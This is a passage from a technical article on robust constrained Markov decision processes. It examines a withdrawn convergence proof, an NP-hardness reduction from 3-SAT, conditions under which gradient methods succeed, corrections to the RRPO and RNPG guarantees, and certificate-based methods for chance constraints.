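The second model is the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped. "Always a₁" never enters s₊, so it incurs cost only when an episode starts there, and its cost is 0.1 in both models. "Always a₂" passes through s₊ once if the episode starts in the wrong one of s₁ and s₂, so its cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505.

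Gradient steps from "always a₂" don't lead to "always a₁". Suppose the controller plays a₁ in s₁ with a small probability x. In the first model, this only delays the trip through s₊, which lowers the cost by about 0.04x. In the second model, "always a₂" settles in s₁. Playing a₁ there moves the controller away, and a₂ then sends it back through s₊, which raises the cost by about 7.3x. The worst-case cost therefore rises, and by symmetry the same happens in s₂. Small changes in both states together don't help either. A controller that tosses a fair coin in both states has a cost of about 1.94, so a path of gradual changes from 0.505 to 0.1 would have to pass through higher costs. The paper proves that projected subgradient descent, the gradient method at issue, stays within three step sizes of "always a₂" forever.

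### The false minimax step

The withdrawn proof used the fact that each model taken alone is an ordinary MDP. In an ordinary MDP where every state is a possible starting state, the gradient of a policy that is far from optimal points to a substantial improvement. When there are several worst-case models, each has its own gradient, which points to an improvement in that model.

A subgradient method, however, stops as soon as some weighted average of these gradients gives no improvement. The proof therefore needed the smallest improvement over the individual gradients to equal the smallest improvement over their averages. It derived this from Sion's minimax theorem, which requires a convex set, but a list of separate gradients isn't convex. Suppose the gradients are −1 and 1, and the policy can move by any amount between −1 and 1. Each gradient alone gives an improvement of 1, but their average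 is 0 and gives no improvement.

This happens at "always a₂". The first model's gradient favours a₁ in s₁ and the second model's favours a₁ in s₂, but their average favours a₁ in neither state. Unlike the Lagrangian, the epigraph form was meant to avoid adding conflicting gradients. It succeeds while one amount is strictly the largest, but the conflict returns when two amounts tie or one amount has two worst models.

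The same false claim had appeared in a 2023 paper on robust MDPs by Qiuhao Wang, Ho and Petrik. Their proof has a different error, a sign mistake that bounds a nonnegative quantity by one that is never positive.

### Deciding whether a permitted policy exists

A better algorithm can't fully fix the problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* also proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a robust constrained MDP has any feasible stationary policy, even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and finite.

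The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into a robust constrained MDP. A 3-SAT formula has many clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The MDP has one state per clause and one per variable. An episode runs as follows:

1. The adversary picks a clause, and the controller moves to that clause's state.
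2. The controller picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state, where it stays.
3. In the variable's state, the controller picks "true" or "false" at every step.

Each clause has one constraint, whose cost at each step is low if the controller's choice satisfies the clause and high if it doesn't. The paper sets the costs so that the worst model for a clause's constraint is the one in which the adversary picks that clause.

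A stationary policy has no memory of which clause it came from, so it has to treat a variable the same way in every clause. If an assignment satisfies the whole formula, the policy can follow it and meet every constraint. If no such assignment exists, we can take any policy and set each variable to "true" if the policy picks "true" more than half the time, and to "false" otherwise. This assignment fails some clause, so the policy makes the wrong choice at least half the time for each of that clause's three variables. It then breaks the clause's constraint by at least γ²/(2(2 − γ)), or about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. Finding a policy that breaks no constraint by more than 0.3 is therefore just as hard as finding one that meets them all.

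Two features limit what the result implies in practice. The number of constraints grows with the formula, so the proof doesn't cover problems with one or a few constraints. The proof also depends on policies having no memory. A controller that remembers the clause can always pick the value that satisfies it, so in these problems a permitted policy with memory always exists and is easy to find.

A similar proof covers unconstrained robust MDPs when the set of models is finite but not rectangular. In both cases a computer can evaluate any policy and its gradients exactly and quickly. Earlier hardness proofs left open whether the difficulty lay in evaluating policies or in finding good ones.

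### When gradient steps are reliable

The paper gives two conditions under which every stationary point is globally optimal, a property that follows from what it calls subgradient dominance. Either one is enough, provided that every state is a possible starting state:

- For every policy, there is only one worst-case transition model.
- For every policy, one of the worst-case models gives every action in every state at least as high a cost as the other worst-case models do.

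Both rule out the conflict in the example. Under the first, all the tied gradients belong to the same transition model, and averaging costs within one model is harmless. Under the second, an action that improves on the policy in the dominating model also improves on it in all the others.

The first condition covers uncertain costs with known transitions. It also covers the ordinary constrained MDP, because the shortfall is a maximum over several costs in a single transition model. For these problems, the epigraph method's inner search has a guarantee of order 1/ε⁴. The general bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.9, so it guarantees eventual success but is too large to be a useful limit on running time. The second condition covers (s,a)-rectangular sets with a single cost. The paper conjectures that gradient steps also always succeed for s-rectangular sets,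 but this is an open question.

A robust constrained MDP generally meets neither condition, because two amounts can tie while having different worst transition models. The conditions aren't necessary, though. In the maintenance machine, the missing reward and the missing maintenance tie at the best permitted policy and have different worst models. Playing a₁ more often always increases the missing reward and reduces the missing maintenance, so their maximum has only one local minimum, and gradient steps find it.

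### Which guarantees remain

The guarantee that the epigraph method finds a near-optimal policy for robust constrained MDPs has been withdrawn. The withdrawn result includes the 1/ε⁴ rate that other papers, such as those on RRPO and RNPG, use for comparison. The method's reformulation of the problem is still exact, and the theorem on conflicting gradients in the Lagrangian still stands.

**RRPO.** Ma and colleagues had already corrected their theorem when the 2026 paper listed their setting among the NP-hard ones. The first version guaranteed an error of order 1/√T after T rounds, but the public review discussion revealed that the proof bounded the advantage function incorrectly where it is negative. The corrected error is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the diameter of the uncertainty set. The tolerated violation also contains a term proportional to c, and more training doesn't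 reduce either of these terms.

The new term makes the theorem compatible with the hardness result, since c reaches its maximum of 1 in the hard problems. It also makes the theorem weak, because one step of the proof adds an error of up to 2γc/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in the experiments, this error exceeds the largest possible total of 100 once c is above about 0.00005. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm for ordinary constrained MDPs should have the same kind of bound. For example, solving one central model with a tightened limit gives such a bound without violating the constraint.

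**RNPG.** The 2026 paper doesn't mention RNPG, although Ghosh is an author of both. RNPG's proof doesn't use subgradient dominance, so the two-model example doesn't refute it. The hardness result does rule out reading the abstract of Ganguly and Ghosh as a statement about all robust constrained MDPs with rectangular sets, unless P = NP. The theorems can hold only because of their assumptions, and these are restrictive:

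- No model in the uncertainty set may make a transition 1/γ times as likely as the nominal model does. At γ = 0.99 this allows an increase of about 1%. The maintenance machine with nominal p = 0.5 and a range of [0.25, 0.75] passes at γ = 0.5 and fails at γ = 0.9. The 3-SAT problems fail once the formula has at least 1/γ clauses.
- One policy must have the lowest score from every starting state. The machine fails this test at γ = 0.5. Starting from s₁, it has already collected enough maintenance, so "always a₀" is best, but starting from s₀ it has to play a₁ some of the time.
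- For the faster rate, the best permitted policy must meet every limit with room to spare. Small changes then keep it permitted, so it is a local optimum of the problem without constraints. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular and every state is a possible start, the second condition above makes it a global optimum. The faster rate then applies only to problems in which the constraints don't reduce the best reward at all.

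The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the policy with the lowest score from every state is also at least as good from every state on whichever single cost is largest at the start. But a policy can have the lowest score from some state because it reduces a violation, even though its objective cost from that state is higher. The step is valid with one cost, the setting the idea comes from, but not with several. The stated rates may still be correct, but the published argument doesn't establish them.

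The hardness proofs do not refute the average-cost method's guarantee. They concern discounted totals and use states that the controller can never leave. The average-cost paper assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes these constructions. Nobody has yet shown whether the average-cost problem is hard under that assumption.

### Certificates for a chance constraint

Probability constraints pose a different problem for a learner. It can check one policy's probability of failure by simulation, but this provides little information about other policies, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of states. In September 2026, Lu and Yi proposed Bellman distributional certificates, which use the same data to check every candidate.

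The method tracks the remaining budget in whole units of size η. The budget starts slightly below the true limit, with the difference covering all costs after a final step H. The cost at step h, discounted by γʰ, is rounded up to whole units and subtracted. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget runs out, starting in state s at step h with b units left. If the policy picks action a there and b′ is the budget after paying for it, then

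q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where the sum runs over next states s′. At step H, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. Because all rounding is cautious, a policy that passes this test also meets the original constraint.

The learner doesn't know P, so for each state-action pair it draws n samples of the next state and forms a confidence set of plausible transition probabilities. The certificate uses the recursion above but takes the highest value that any member of the confidence set gives at each step. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the certificate is never below the true probability of failure. This holds for all policies at once, including those the learner chooses after seeing the data, so the learner doesn't need fresh samples for each policy.

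For S states and A actions, the number of samples that the method needs is of order

S A [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

up to logarithmic factors and the maximum number of next states per action, which must be known. The first term is the usual price of learning the reward to within ε. The second is the price of certifying safety when the comparison policy has a margin of ρ in its failure probability. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the reward and a margin of one percentage point make the two terms equal, at about 100,000 samples per state-action pair before constants. Lu and Yi prove that no learner can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Chance constraints are thus not much more expensive in data than expected-cost constraints.

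The theorem assumes a planning oracle, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among all those with a valid certificate. Lu and Yi don't claim that such a solver runs in polynomial time. The planning problem evaluates the reward in the estimated model and the failure probability in a pessimistic one, and the same structure caused the gap in the maintenance machine example. The tables are also large. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a budget of 1, the theorem's settings give 95 steps and about 1,280 budget levels, or about 120,000 entries for every original state.

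The comparison policy can also be poor, because the method considers only deterministic policies. In the two-step example, the only permitted deterministic policy earns nothing. Rounding can also exclude good policies. With that example's limit of d = 0, the rounded budget is negative from the start, so even "always safe" fails the test. Writing the same requirement as d = 0.5 avoids this, because every risky action costs 1. If no policy passes, the algorithm reports the problem as unresolved and returns no policy.

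For randomised policies, Lu and Yi offer a model-free method, which improves the policy from sampled trajectories without estimating P. Its guarantee is weaker, since it only bounds the expected KKT residual by ε after about 1/ε³ samples. This residual measures how far a policy and its multipliers are from satisfying the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. A small value means that the policy is nearly stationary, but a much better permitted policy may exist. The analysis therefore still involves multipliers. The method tests every policy on separate data before accepting it, so the evidence for safety doesn't depend on how well the optimisation went.
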